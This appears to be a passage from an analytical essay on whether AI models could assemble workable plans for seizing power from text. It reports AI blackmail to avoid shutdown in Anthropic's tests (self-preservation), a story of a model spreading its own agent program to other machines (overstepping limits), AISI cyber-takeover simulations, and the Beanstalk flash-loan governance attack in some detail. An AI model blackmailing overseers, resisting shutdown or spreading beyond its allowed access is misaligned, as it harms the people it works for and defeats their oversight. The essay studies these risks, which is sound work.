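Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers acknowledge that the AI's advantage may not hold over persuaders people already know and trust.

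It is hard to say how much of the AI's skill came from guides, because the researchers used finished commercial models that had learned from guides, ordinary conversation and later training. The claims the models made must come largely from news, reports and reference works, when they weren't invented. Earlier models also had access to guides and did worse. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model, won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. The comparison is loose because raters in that study judged who had won, not whether their own minds had changed. Still, the available guides can't have changed much between the two generations of models, so the improvement probably has more to do with the models' speed, range of facts and training. A better model may also get more out of the same guides.

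### Software

An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Security researchers publish exploits partly so that defenders can test their own systems. A working exploit is a complete plan, because running it takes no judgement or experience, and it works for anyone who runs it against a machine with that flaw. It stops working once the machine's owner installs a fix. The user must know whether a particular machine has the flaw, but a program can often find this out by probing the machine.

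A single exploit rarely gives an intruder control of an organisation's whole network. The intruder has to chain many steps together, and the chain differs from one network to the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether AI models can complete such a chain. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has around 20 machines in four sections, and the AI starts without any passwords.

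In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. By May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulation in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Later models improved again. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* says that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the first simulation, and that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about seven months on such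 tests.

If every step were equally hard, a 30% chance of finishing all 32 steps would mean about a 96% chance of completing each one, and a 60% chance of finishing would mean about 98%. The models also had feedback throughout, because each command either worked or failed, and a model that failed could try something else.

These tests are fairly good evidence that models can apply written techniques to new situations. Unlike the block puzzles that models solve well, the simulated networks didn't come with a complete description, so the models had to explore them and choose suitable methods. They presumably learned those methods largely from text, but developers also train models heavily on programming after pretraining, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed.

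The simulations were easier than many real networks. AISI gave the models network access, no defenders were active, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. In April, AISI said it couldn't tell from these results whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a fair reason not to treat one company's model as unique, and it makes the transfer of written technique look more general.

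### An organisation that runs on code

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its money and voting rules in programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Members hold tokens that carry votes, and when a proposal wins, the program can carry it out without an official's approval. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, explains that whoever holds a simple majority of voting tokens can generally pass any proposal and so take control.

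Beanstalk was an organisation of this kind. It issued a digital currency, the Bean, which was supposed to stay at one dollar. People who deposited Beans, or shares in certain trading pools, received votes in return. Ordinary proposals had to wait until voting closed, but an emergency route let a proposal take effect sooner if it was at least a day old and had two thirds of the votes. This route counted votes as they stood when it was used, so a deposit made seconds earlier counted as much as one made months before.

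On 16 April 2022 somebody deposited enough to submit two proposals. One offered $250,000 to Ukraine. The other would transfer Beanstalk's funds to the person who had submitted it, but, as Stephens explains in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, it relied on code that wasn't yet in place, so voters couldn't read what they were being asked to approve. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) instead treats the donation and the theft as a single disguised proposal. A day later the attacker took out flash loans, which a borrower has to repay within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction is void, so lenders don't ask for security. The attacker borrowed just over $1 billion, turned it into deposits, passed the hostile proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans. Morris (2022) reports in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* that emptying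 the account took 13 seconds.

*Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, by the security firm CertiK, lists what the attacker deposited and withdrew. Subtracting the deposit of about 854 million pool shares from the withdrawals leaves about 81 million pool shares, 69 million Beans and $33 million worth of ether (another digital currency) that belonged to everyone else. At one dollar for each Bean and each share, that comes to $183 million, close to the widely reported loss of $182 million.

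To hold two thirds of the votes, the attacker needed about $366 million, twice the combined deposits of everyone else, and had more than double that amount. If votes had been exactly proportional to the value of deposits, the attacker would have held 82% of them. CertiK reports just over 78%, presumably because they weren't.

The attacker kept about $77 million, much less than $182 million. After repaying the loans, including about $900,000 in fees on the main one, the attacker had some $44 million in dollar-linked currencies and the $33 million in ether. The total matches the figure in Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the development team's statement. The attacker also held 36 million Beans, which the team destroyed. Most of the rest was lost to fees and poor exchange rates as the attacker cashed out. The Bean fell to about 6.5 cents.

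Whether this was a power grab depends on what counts as the rules. As Stephens points out, the program did what its code specified, so in one sense the attacker broke no rule. But the depositors had not agreed to a rule that let a stranger take everything, and few of them would have called it a legitimate vote. *SoK* separates attacks from legitimate votes by how the majority treats the minority. Members of another organisation, DigixDAO, voted to dissolve it and share out its funds in proportion to their holdings. The survey doesn't count that as an attack, as it would if the majority had kept everything for itself.

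The complete plan is now public. *Hack Analysis*, by gmhacker.eth, presents it as a 257-line program, a simplified version that takes only some of the funds. When run against a copy of the blockchain as it stood just before the first step, the program made a profit of about $42 million. No coup history comes with a similar program that readers can run to see that the plan works. Carrying out the plan requires only a stake worth roughly $200,000 and lenders willing to make flash loans.

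Part of the idea was also public before the attack. In February 2022 a user warned in Beanstalk's chat room that its rules didn't account for attacks of this kind, according to The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million*. The founders' account replied that such manipulation wasn't a concern until the voting token could be traded. Five days before the theft, another user asked about flash loans, and the answer dealt only with price manipulation. Stephens says that takeovers funded this way were still new and largely undocumented at the time. These warnings are compatible with that, since neither user described how to carry out such a takeover. A capable reader could have worked out the rest from the public code, as the attacker evidently did.

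The published program no longer works against Beanstalk, whose members have since moved voting off the blockchain. Under the proposal for the new system, which Goverland reproduces, a group of key-holders would check that each proposal matched its description before carrying it out. Stephens mentions two other organisations that were attacked in different ways. Audius lost $6 million in July 2022 after an attacker exploited a flaw to award themselves votes, and at Tornado Cash in May 2023 a routine-looking proposal concealed code that gave the attacker a majority. The Beanstalk plan alone would not have been enough to carry out either attack, although all three exploited the way a program counted votes.

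*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes a later attack, in July 2024, on the lending system Compound. Over four months, 29 accounts bought large numbers of voting tokens. Forum members suspected that the attackers held about 325,000, but they had more than 680,000. They cast over four fifths of the votes for their proposal in the last 34 minutes of voting, when other members had little time to respond. As well as using code, the attackers had to hide their strength, judge what other members believed and choose their moment, much as coup plotters do. Afterwards, Compound's members voted to give someone the power to veto such proposals.

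### From a protocol to a state

The targets differ mainly in what carries out the text, and in whether an attacker can rehearse.

| Target | What carries out the text | Rehearsal | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audience | Readers | Possible on strangers | Time, rival messages, distrust |
| A computer network | Computers | Possible on a similar network | A fix, or active defenders |
| A protocol like Beanstalk | The protocol's own program | Possible on an exact copy | A change of rules, or a veto |
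| A state | Soldiers and officials | Almost impossible | Enough people refusing |

A program carries out any valid instruction, but soldiers may refuse an order if they expect the other side to win. Beanstalk's deposits, thresholds and code were also visible to everyone, so the attacker could calculate in advance that the vote would pass. An army has no published threshold for how much support a coup needs, and plotters can't practise on a private copy of it. Coup leaders also have to stay in power afterwards, whereas Beanstalk's team shut down its voting system soon after the theft, and the attacker left with money but no lasting control.

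Persuasion is better suited to winning votes than to recruiting plotters. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. Suppose 60% of a group oppose something, all the opponents talk to the AI, and nobody switches the other way. Support would rise from 40% to about 69%. But if a plot needed to win over ten particular opponents, each with an independent 48% chance of changing their mind, the chance of winning over all ten would be about 1 in 1,500. The real chance would be even lower, because an officer deciding whether to commit treason has much more to lose than a volunteer discussing British policy.

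Each kind of text could still help with part of a larger power grab. An AI system that could persuade strangers might replace some of the propaganda network that the CIA had in Iran, and a theft on the scale of Beanstalk's would cover the known payments to General Zahedi and his colleagues many times over, even after inflation. Breaking into private accounts might reveal some of the local facts that published text lacks, such as officers' loyalties. But money and information are only useful to a plotter who has people to use them on, as the CIA had with the shah and willing officers. Whether a model could combine such parts into a working plan is a separate question.

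After their attacks, both Beanstalk and Compound put people back between a vote and its execution. States already have such people at almost every step, which is much of the reason that a text can drain a protocol's funds but can't by itself take over a government. A state that let programs make payments or issue orders without anyone's approval would lose some of that protection.

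## Why the most extreme plans in text are mostly fiction

Whoever drained Beanstalk left a record that other people could copy, but larger seizures of power leave fewer such records. Plotters have overthrown governments hundreds of times since 1945, but nobody has ever taken over the world, so every text about how to do it is a story, a forecast, speculation or a fake. An agent that keeps whichever plan is supposed to bring the most power will therefore tend to keep an invented one.

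### Invented plans have no upper limit

Real coup plotters are few, and they have strong reasons to write little down. The Cline Center lists only 880 coup attempts in about eight decades, and a successful coup gives the plotters only one country. Novelists, screenwriters and game designers can invent as many plots as they like, describe the secret meetings in full, and make the goal control of the whole world without any extra research.

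The table uses made-up numbers to show how this changes the mix of authentic and fictional plans. A plan counts as authentic if real people carried it out or seriously meant to.

| What the plan would seize | Authentic plans | Invented plans | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company or local council | 100,000 | 50,000 | 33% |
| A state | 2,000 | 20,000 | 91% |
| Several states at once | 50 | 10,000 | 99.5% |
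| The world | 20 | 20,000 | 99.9% |

The 20 authentic plans in the last row represent plans by cult leaders and others who sincerely hoped to rule the world. None of them succeeded. Real conquerors have taken several states at once, and some left detailed plans, but those plans usually assume the conqueror already has a large army.

A famous coup appears in thousands of news reports, histories and encyclopedia entries, so most of the pages a model is trained on about overthrowing a government may well be true. But most of those pages repeat the same outline, and few add any steps. No one has ever taken over the world, so there are no true accounts of that to repeat.

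Some invented plans are also presented as real. The best-known purported plan for ruling the world, *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, is an antisemitic forgery, and its forgers copied much of it from an 1864 French political satire. An agent that filtered out only novels would keep both the *Protocols* and the American proposal against Castro.

A judge can avoid the bottom row by multiplying the power a plan would bring by its chance of success, but it has to be very good at estimating small chances. Suppose controlling the world is worth 200 times as much as controlling one state, and the best coup plan has a 5% chance of working. The judge will prefer a plan to control the world if it estimates that plan's chance of success at more than $0.05/200$, or one in 4,000. The true chance might be one in a billion. A judge that found the story far-fetched and gave its plan a 1% chance would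 still score that plan 40 times as high as the coup.

### How much of the training text is fiction

Older training sets mixed named sources, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and a collection of books, so people could see roughly how much of the text came from each. Recent sets contain trillions of tokens from a single crawl of the web and come with no summary of their contents, as Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Organize the Web*. They had a small model label every page in 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. They had trained it to copy the labels of a much larger model, which would have cost too much to run on all the text.

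Topic and format were almost independent. They scored about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means that knowing one doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that one determines the other. This may not hold for taking over the world, which is a much narrower subject than any of these broad topics. If it did, fiction would make up about the same share of writing about seizing power as of writing about gardening.

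Developers also change the mixture of text before training. One popular filter keeps pages that a model rates as educational. Wettig and colleagues found that it increases the share of much the same kinds of page as the mixture they had optimised for a general-knowledge exam, which contains extra science, history, health and academic writing. Text filtered this way probably contains more about real coups and less about invented ones.

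The share of fiction therefore differs from model to model, and a guess of 1% to 10% seems reasonable. Suppose a page of fiction is 20 times as likely as a page of non-fiction to describe a plot against a government. Fiction would then make up 17% of the pages that describe such plots if it is 1% of all the text, and 69% if it is 10%. Accounts of successful takeovers of the world are all fiction, whatever the overall share.

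### Signs that a plan is authentic

An agent could look for signs that a text is real, such as dates, file numbers, budgets and the dull tone of official memos. By Bayes' rule, finding such a sign divides the odds that a plan is invented by how many times likelier the sign is in authentic text than in invented text. Approval from a judge who can only read plans changes the odds in the same way.

In the last row of the table, invented plans outnumber authentic ones by 1,000 to 1. A sign that is 50 times as likely to appear in an authentic plan as in an invented one is very strong evidence of authenticity. But among plans with that sign, invented ones still outnumber authentic ones by $1000/50$, or 20 to 1, so about 95% are invented.

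The same sign works much better for plans to seize a single state, where the table has ten invented plans for every authentic one. Among plans with the sign, that ratio falls to 0.2 to 1, so 83% of them are authentic. An agent can therefore find a real coup plan fairly easily, but it mostly can't find a real plan for seizing the world.

If the signs were independent, a second one of equal strength would lower the worldwide odds that a plan is invented from 20 to 1 to 0.4 to 1, and most of the plans with both signs would be authentic. But the signs usually aren't independent. A novelist who presents a chapter as a leaked intelligence file will add the stamp, the code names and the dull tone together. If, among plans with the first sign, the second were only twice as likely in an authentic plan as in an invented one, the odds would still be 10 to 1.

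Even a perfect test of authenticity would leave the agent with 20 plans that all failed.

### Asking a model for reality

A user can put the signs in the request, rather than search for them, and tell the model that the plan is real. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) works out in detail what this can achieve. The paper treats a language model as a program that predicts what a set of "cameras" will show, where the cameras are the process that collects web pages into training data. A prompt amounts to telling the model that the cameras have recorded certain words, and the model continues with whatever would most probably follow them.

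A user's prompt can therefore establish only that a text exists, not that it is true. If the prompt is a heading that describes a plan as successful, the model will write whatever usually follows such headings.

Hubinger and colleagues give an example from AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added the name of a respected research group to the title, the model wrote a report that was presented as a full solution but stayed in generalities. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt or only its guess at what such a report would contain. Someone who asks a model for "the plan that succeeded" has the same difficulty.

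Hubinger and colleagues give the example of "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be the title of a serious book or of an April Fools' joke, and the model has to infer which. They suggest adding evidence to the prompt that the book is serious, such as that it was still online weeks later, that reliable newspapers covered it, and that experts signed statements that it was correct. Developers could also label each training document with its date and web address, so that a user could ask for a page from a particular trustworthy site. Hubinger and colleagues expect these methods to solve the problem of distinguishing fiction from serious text in the long run.

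The paper may be right about textbooks, since serious textbooks exist. It is harder to see how the methods would work for a takeover of the world. The obvious evidence to add would be newspaper reports of the new world government, but such reports appear in a model's training data only in novels and games, so adding them could easily make the model more confident that it is writing fiction. The paper describes a similar effect with video, where a clip that subtly breaks the laws of physics might lead a model to treat it as an animated film.

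Plans for extreme seizures of power are usually about the future, and Hubinger and colleagues found some evidence that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. They asked it whether newspaper excerpts with different dates were authentic, and it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But its answers were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a story about snow in New York in July. The researchers only "weakly" believed that the model treated writing about the future as fiction and wanted more study, and GPT-3.5 is now an old model.

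Their larger worry is the opposite case, in which the prompt gives overwhelming evidence that something very unlikely is real and the model has to infer some explanation for it. They compare a brilliant chess game from 1990, which almost certainly came from two grandmasters, with one from 2022, which almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, if the prompt strongly indicates that a text is a complete solution to alignment, the model might infer that a deceptive superintelligent AI wrote it to manipulate people, and then imitate that AI. It could do this without having trained on anything by such an AI, as long as it had learned that one could exist.

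The same reasoning applies to a plan for seizing the world that comes with proof that it works. No human has written one, so the most likely author is a machine. As with Jermyn's simulated AI, imitating a brilliant author doesn't by itself give the model a method that works. The imitation could still be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people should not trust a human doing his best to act like a hostile superintelligence, even though acting like one makes him no cleverer.

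### What a thriller has to do

A thriller has to keep people reading and seem believable while they read it. Its author therefore researches details that readers might check or enjoy, such as a city's layout, the names of weapons, and who reports to whom in a ministry. The author can make up anything readers can't check, including most of what decides whether a real plot succeeds.

Recruitment is dangerous for a real plotter, but it is the easiest step to fake in fiction. In a novel, the colonel hesitates briefly and then agrees because the story requires it. Secrecy is also easy to fake, since nobody informs on the plot until the novelist wants them to. Guards look away at the right moment, a rich man with a grudge provides the money, and every message arrives.

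Also, in many thrillers the plotters are the villains and their plan has to fail, so the author builds in a flaw for someone to discover in time. An agent that copied a famous fictional plan might be copying one that was designed to fail.

Adding detail to such a plan makes it more convincing but less likely to work. If a plan has 30 steps and a reader finds each of them 95% believable, the whole plan has only a $0.95^{30}$, or 21%, chance of working, even if the reader's estimates are right. Readers rarely do that multiplication and tend to find more detailed stories more plausible. A judge trained on their reactions would probably do the same.

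Some novelists do serious research. Frederick Forsyth's *The Dogs of War* (1974) is about mercenaries who set out to overthrow the ruler of a small African republic, and much of the book deals with how they buy weapons and a ship. A reader could learn something true from those chapters. But Forsyth invented both the plan and the republic, Zangaro, so he could make the ruler's guards weak enough for the plan to work. To use the plan, a reader would need a real country with the same weaknesses, a sponsor with the same money, and experienced mercenaries.

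Frederick Forsyth's novel *The Dogs of War* is about as good a source of plans as fiction offers, and its plot is to seize one small state. Forsyth could research the arms trade because people buy arms, but nobody can research a takeover of the world in the same way, because none has happened.

### Stories and scenarios about AI takeover

The strongest objection to this dismissal of fiction is that some writers know the subject and try hard to be realistic. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI and statistics, published the short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* in 2022. In it, an AI breaks out of a training run and takes over the world. The story links its account of the AI's training to real research papers. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is a forecast in the form of a story. It follows an AI company through successive models,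 with estimates of computing power and of how much the models speed up research. In one of its two endings, AI systems wipe out humanity.

Unlike spy novels, both works are attempts to get the mechanisms right, and some of the early steps look more realistic now than when they were written. An AI that breaks into computer networks was close to fiction in 2022, but AISI has since watched models take over simulated networks.

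The later steps are different. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI called Agent-4 has to design its successor, Agent-5. To do this safely, it must work out how to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. The passage doesn't solve this problem, which is reasonable, because a solution would be a major scientific discovery. Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 turn the passage into a test question in which the AI has already developed "novel techniques" for the purpose, but the question doesn't describe them either.

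A takeover scenario can therefore be a sensible forecast without being a plan that a reader could carry out. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 succeeds because it has abilities that no reader has, and because people keep giving AI systems more authority. An agent with limited computing power lacks those abilities, so the scenario gives it only a list of goals in a plausible order. That list could still be useful to a more capable system, or to one that can work out the missing steps, and the same is true of the better science fiction.

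### Motives and roles

Fiction may be much better at teaching a model how an AI is supposed to behave than at teaching it a workable plan. A thriller can invent every step of the plot and still show clearly who wants power, why they want it, and what such a character does when threatened. A model that learns to play an assistant has already been trained on thousands of stories in which the machine turns on its owners.

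Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AIs leads it to make bad choices. They trained four small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the text about AI. They trained the baseline on ordinary web text. For the second model, they filtered out most text about AI, as well as text about sinister intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, which removed 9.3% of the main training data. They trained the third on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AIs do the wrong thing when the stakes are high, and the fourth on similar documents in which AIs do the right thing. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text and included mock research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots.

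They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which helped the AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or deceive somebody. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether the effect carried over.

| Text the model learned from | Bad choice, covered scenarios | Bad choice, held-out scenarios | Covered scenarios after assistant training |
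|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Removing text about AI reduced the bad choices, including in the held-out scenarios. This is good evidence that what people write about AI affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI. The result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from fiction, because the filter also removed news and safety research.

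Adding documents about badly behaved AIs had a much weaker effect, raising the rate by six points on the covered scenarios and not at all on the others. But when the researchers added such documents only in the last 1% of training, the rate on the covered scenarios rose to 74%. Documents about well-behaved AIs worked far better than filtering. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is because many of them describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it, whereas the model trained on filtered text had read very little about such situations.

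The last column shows the models after the researchers had trained them as chat assistants and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had read about well-behaved AIs kept its lead. The one that had read about badly behaved AIs throughout its training now did better than the baseline, choosing badly 21% of the time against 34%. One possible explanation is that a model needs a clear idea of bad behaviour before later training can discourage it. Models that had read the bad examples only at the end did not beat the baseline, and still chose badly 43% of the time.

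With only two options, a model that guesses will choose badly half the time. So will one that always picks the first option, because the researchers showed each question in both orders and averaged the results. The baseline model had the strongest tendency to choose by position, so part of its 45% may come from confusion. The model also only picks from the actions it is given, so it never has to think of the bad one or carry it out. The researchers say they measured propensities, not execution, and that their models are well behind the best ones. They didn't have the resources to train each model several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

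Tice and colleagues also tried training on stories alone. One set consisted of old novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, so that Huckleberry Finn travels with one, and another consisted of 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character. Both did much worse than the documents that dealt directly with AIs in difficult situations. The researchers think one reason may be that most of a story is about scenery, plot and other characters. If so, a model that reads a novel gets little information about how an AI should behave, and presumably even less about how to carry out the characters' plans.

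It is unclear how long such lessons last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught a small model compassion for animals with about 3,000 synthetic documents. The model scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a model that had learned from example conversations, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. Tice and colleagues used billions of tokens of documents and found that the effect lasted. The amount of text may explain the difference, but the two groups also taught different values and used different tests.

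### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

In Anthropic's best-known test of this kind, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, some models blackmailed him, and Claude Opus 4 did so most often, in 96% of runs.

In the longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated where this behaviour came from. Anthropic's later training might have rewarded it by accident, or might have failed to remove something the model had learned from the text it was first trained on. They concluded that the second explanation was mostly right. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model didn't use tools such as an email account. The researchers think that the model, finding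 itself in an unfamiliar situation, took the prompt for "the beginning of a dramatic story" and did what an AI in such a story would do.

In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model had learned good behaviour as part of one character and relied on its older ideas about AI when it played another. The researchers then gave models extra training on invented stories about AIs that behave well. This training reduced blackmail, even though none of the stories dealt with it. Combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the stories cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

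Kutasov and colleagues say that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. Anthropic went a little further on X, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The experiments support this explanation only indirectly, because good stories could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues is closer to a direct test, though it used much smaller models and multiple-choice questions. Kutasov and colleagues also don't know which feature of their stories helped. They wrote many of them to show a character with good "mental health", but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

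The blackmail plan was workable because the test supplied everything that written plans usually lack. The emails contained the target's name, his secret, the deadline and a way to reach him. The model may have got the idea that an AI in this position fights back from stories, and it needed very little method beyond that. A coup requires far more local facts, which no single inbox is likely to contain. But an AI agent with access to an organisation's email would have many of the facts it needed for a smaller seizure of power inside that organisation.

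Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, meaning that none resorted to blackmail. The test covers one set of scenarios, and in a July 2026 follow-up Anthropic reported harmful actions by models in other simulated workplaces.

Developers can therefore change some of what a model takes from fiction about AI. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that had identical safety training but ended up with different values, because they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. People disagree about whether this will be enough for more capable systems. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* doubted that removing examples of badly behaved AIs from the training text would work for long, because a sufficiently intelligent model would work out reasons to behave badly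 by itself. That is plausible for seizing power, since control over people and resources helps with most goals, and a model could work this out without reading fiction. The commenter still thought it was a good idea to start a model in the right direction.

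## Whether a model can assemble a plan that no text contains

A model could assemble a workable plan from several sources, taking the aim from a coup history, the method from a manual, and the names and dates from whatever it can read about its situation. Anthropic's blackmail test was a small example, in which the model probably got the idea from stories and took the facts from the company's emails. This possibility is the main objection to the reply, because it remains even if no history, handbook or novel contains an executable plan.

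Stages copied from one successful coup fitted together at least once, but stages taken from different coups may not. If a model builds a ten-stage plan and takes each stage from a different coup, there are 45 pairs of stages, and any pair might clash. For example, a plotter can't surprise a garrison that an earlier stage has alerted. If each pair has a 95% chance of fitting, independently of the others, all 45 fit about 10% of the time. With 20 stages there are 190 pairs, and the chance falls to about 1 in 17,000.

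A model that understands why the stages of a plan conflict can avoid most of these failures, so it matters whether models learn methods from text or only accounts of particular events.

### A program that looks for its own details

In 2022 a LessWrong user called Veedrac made the objection in a story, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. The main character has built a text predictor with better intuition than any human, and lists reasons why it can't be dangerous. It has no wants or memory, and each answer takes the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. It learned from both fact and fiction and has no preference for acting on the real world. It doesn't know the date, whom it works for or how any particular factory is laid out, so a disastrous plan from it would surely get some detail wrong.

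The builder asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the builder asks for a better way, the model writes a program a few lines long. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it for code to carry out each one, and runs whatever code the model returns.

The builder reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if it had run. The program might have crashed or placed many orders. Or one copy of the model might have detected that the copies were uncoordinated and rewritten the program so that they shared information. In this version, the program spreads to other computers through a command it finds in the machine's history, keeps its results in a database, and shuts down its less organised branches. Veedrac argues that the model proposes such a program because the developers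 trained it to give good answers, and a program that pursues the goal is a good answer to the question, even though nobody gave the model a wish to become an agent. If the builder forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling a different model.

Of the three limits on planning (imprecise details, no memory and no grounding in reality), the limit on details matters most because the paperclip program avoids it. A coup plan has to include details such as the colonel's name. The paperclip program is a plan for finding plans, so it can leave out such details until a copy of the model needs them and can look them up. A model could easily learn to write such a program from text, even if no text contains a workable plan for the goal itself.

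The lack of memory is a minor obstacle, since the program can keep notes on disk. The lack of grounding helps Veedrac's argument because the model needs no motive when it is only playing the part of a helpful assistant. But it also hurts the argument, because the model lacks the information needed to call itself and makes up a command that Veedrac admits is realistic but incorrect. The published program also misspells one of its own variables, so the second request would contain a blank where the idea should be. The misspelling is presumably Veedrac's mistake, but it illustrates how a plan that reads well can fail when somebody runs it.

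The dangerous ending therefore also depends on the assumption that the copies notice such faults and fix them. Veedrac thinks any sufficiently smart model would foresee that programs fail. The assumption was speculative in 2022, but products that call a model in a loop, run its code and show it the error messages are now common, so it looks fairly safe for software. For anything outside a computer, the program would also need a way to act and a way to see what happened.

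### Methods learned from many documents

To look for signs that models learn methods and not only answers, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to trace a model's answers back to its training documents. They used influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates how a model's answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. An influence score of 1 means the document raised the natural logarithm of the answer's probability by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

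The researchers studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line through two points. Ranking all of a model's training text for one question would take about as much computing as training the model, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents.

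If a model looks up its answers, they should appear in its most influential documents. The researchers found the answer among the top 500 documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though answers to individual steps appeared elsewhere in the sample.

Documents that explained the method ranked near the top instead. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, but there was no such link for most factual questions.

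So a model can learn a method from documents about other cases and apply it to a case that no document covers. This is good but narrow evidence for the objection. Documents that helped with one kind of mathematics mostly didn't help with another, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn to time a coup from railway schedules. Ruis and colleagues also admit that the models might rely on rare documents that their sample missed, though they think this unlikely. There is also no page that gives a correct formula for winning over a garrison, whereas thousands give the correct formula for a slope.

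Some skills may not depend on subject matter. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tested this by training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, and reports that doing so improved their later learning in several fields. If so, a model could be good at organising a plan in a field about which it has read little, though it would still need some knowledge to organise.

### Chess programs that outplay their teachers

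A model can also do better than every person it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in games from Lichess, a chess website. The training data included the moves and results but not the board or the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, which is weak, and the other two from players rated up to 1300 and up to 1500. The researchers measured each model's rating in 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

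The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500 when the researchers made them choose their most probable move almost every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't play better than those players.

The explanation is a kind of majority vote. Suppose each weak player finds the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six worse moves, each 10% of the time. A model that imitates these players exactly, picking moves at random in the same proportions, also finds the best move 40% of the time. If it instead always plays its most probable move, it finds the best move every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that under their assumptions a model can't beat its best teacher by exact imitation, because its average result is the average of theirs. To beat its best teacher, it has to favour the more probable moves.

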